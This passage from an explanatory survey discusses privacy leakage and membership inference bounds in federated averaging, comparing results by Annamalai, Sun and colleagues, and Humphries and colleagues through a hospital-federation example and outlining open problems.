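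Annamalai proved that releasing only the final model does not reduce leakage for every loss. He constructed a loss whose gradient makes the parameters store a running total of the evidence about a record, updated at each step. The final model then reveals as much as all the earlier versions together, and an attack on it reached the theoretical maximum. This doesn't contradict Chien and Li, since a loss that stores information so precisely presumably breaks their condition on the gradient. Nobody would use this loss in practice, but it shows that any general proof that hiding the earlier versions reduces leakage has to exclude such losses.

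### A bound for noisy FedAvg

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, come closest to combining the parts of FedAvg. Each of $K$ clients takes $E$ local steps per round, with gradients clipped to length $C$, and adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its model. If the learning rate in round $r$ is $\lambda/r$, they prove that one record can shift the final global model by at most

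$$\frac{2\lambda C E}{\sigma\sqrt{K}}\sqrt{2-\frac{1}{R}}$$

standard deviations after $R$ rounds. More local steps weaken the guarantee and more clients strengthen it, while going from one round to any larger number weakens it by at most 41%. They compare this with eight earlier analyses in which the guarantee weakens, or the noise has to grow, as the number of rounds increases.

In this case, however, the limit comes from the shrinking learning rate. The noise stays the same while a record's effect falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its initial size, and so on. The squares of these effects add up to less than twice the square of the initial effect, however many rounds there are. An observer who saw every global model would face the same limit, so the result does not show that hiding the earlier models helps.

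Sun and colleagues also state a finite limit for a constant learning rate and any smooth loss. That can't be correct in general, because a linear loss is smooth and its gradient is the same at all parameter values. Swapping one record then shifts the model by the same amount in every round. As in the example without fading, the shift grows with $R$ and the noise with $\sqrt{R}$, so the attacker eventually becomes almost certain. Annamalai cites a result for linear losses with the same growth when every step uses all the data.

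The formula also does not account for how many patients hospital D has or how they differ from other hospitals' patients. It limits only what can be learned from the global model, but the server receives D's noisy model before averaging adds the other clients' noise.

### When records depend on one another

Humphries and colleagues show that differential privacy does not always limit membership inference, because a patient's membership can be linked to the rest of the data. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on the patients of one randomly chosen hospital in a city, and the non-members are patients of the other hospitals.

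Anything the model reveals about its typical training patient is now evidence of which hospital the developer picked, and therefore of who the members are. The model could hide each patient's contribution almost perfectly and still reveal the hospital. Comparing one hospital with another means changing all $n$ records, not just one. In the extreme case where all the patients at each hospital have identical records, the only general guarantee left has $e^{n\varepsilon}$ in place of $e^{\varepsilon}$. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 patients, the limit on advantage rises from 0.005 to 0.9999.

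Humphries and colleagues tested ordinary black-box membership inference attacks on models trained with differential privacy. The attacks could identify members perfectly when a clustering algorithm was used to divide the data into dissimilar groups of members and non-members. They stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, which was never meant to hide facts that many records share.

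The same problem arises in a federation whose hospitals treat different populations. A guarantee for each patient's record does not limit how well a server can recognise hospital D's population. A guarantee for each hospital's entire dataset would limit this, but with only four hospitals it would require a lot of noise, because each has a large influence on the average.

### The unsolved problem

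The open problem is to find the best attacker's advantage for each observer of ordinary FedAvg without added noise, or at least to find upper and lower limits close enough to show which setting leaks more. The table shows which factors appear explicitly in the main results so far. Wang and colleagues' bound limits the generalisation gap, while the other results limit or calculate leakage.

| Result | Local dataset size | Client differences | Number of clients | Local steps | Rounds on the same data | What the attacker sees |
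|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage score | Yes | Through the choice of population | Yes | No | No | One average |
| Yagli and colleagues, example | Other clients' sizes | Spread only | Yes | No | No | Combined average |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Combined model |
| Behnia and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | One client's noisy updates |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Last combined model |

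None of these results covers all the factors together, and combining them is difficult. Without added noise, the attacker is uncertain only because it doesn't know things such as the other patients' records, the order of the batches or the random starting point. An attacker that knew all of these could rerun the training with and without the patient and compare the results. A theorem about ordinary FedAvg therefore needs a realistic description of what the attacker doesn't know, including which other patients D might have treated.

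The rounds also affect one another. D's patient changes D's update, which changes the global model, which changes every hospital's update in the next round, so one record affects all the later messages. The formula for repeated averages assumed a fixed correlation between rounds, but in a real network both the correlation and the number of directions in which gradients differ change during training.

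Some factors, such as extra local steps and extra clients, can either help or hinder the attacker. A proof that assumes the worst case at every stage counts only the ways a factor helps the attacker. It may give a valid limit on leakage, but it can't predict whether the factor will increase or reduce leakage overall.

Even a linear model is harder to analyse than a plain average. Suppose the hospitals train one to predict blood pressure from age and weight. Each patient's record changes both the best parameters for hospital D's data and how steeply the loss rises around them, so D's update after several local steps is not a simple average of its patients' contributions. In a neural network, the steepness also depends on the current parameters, and researchers disagree about how the parameters vary between training runs, as in the dispute over the Boltzmann assumption.
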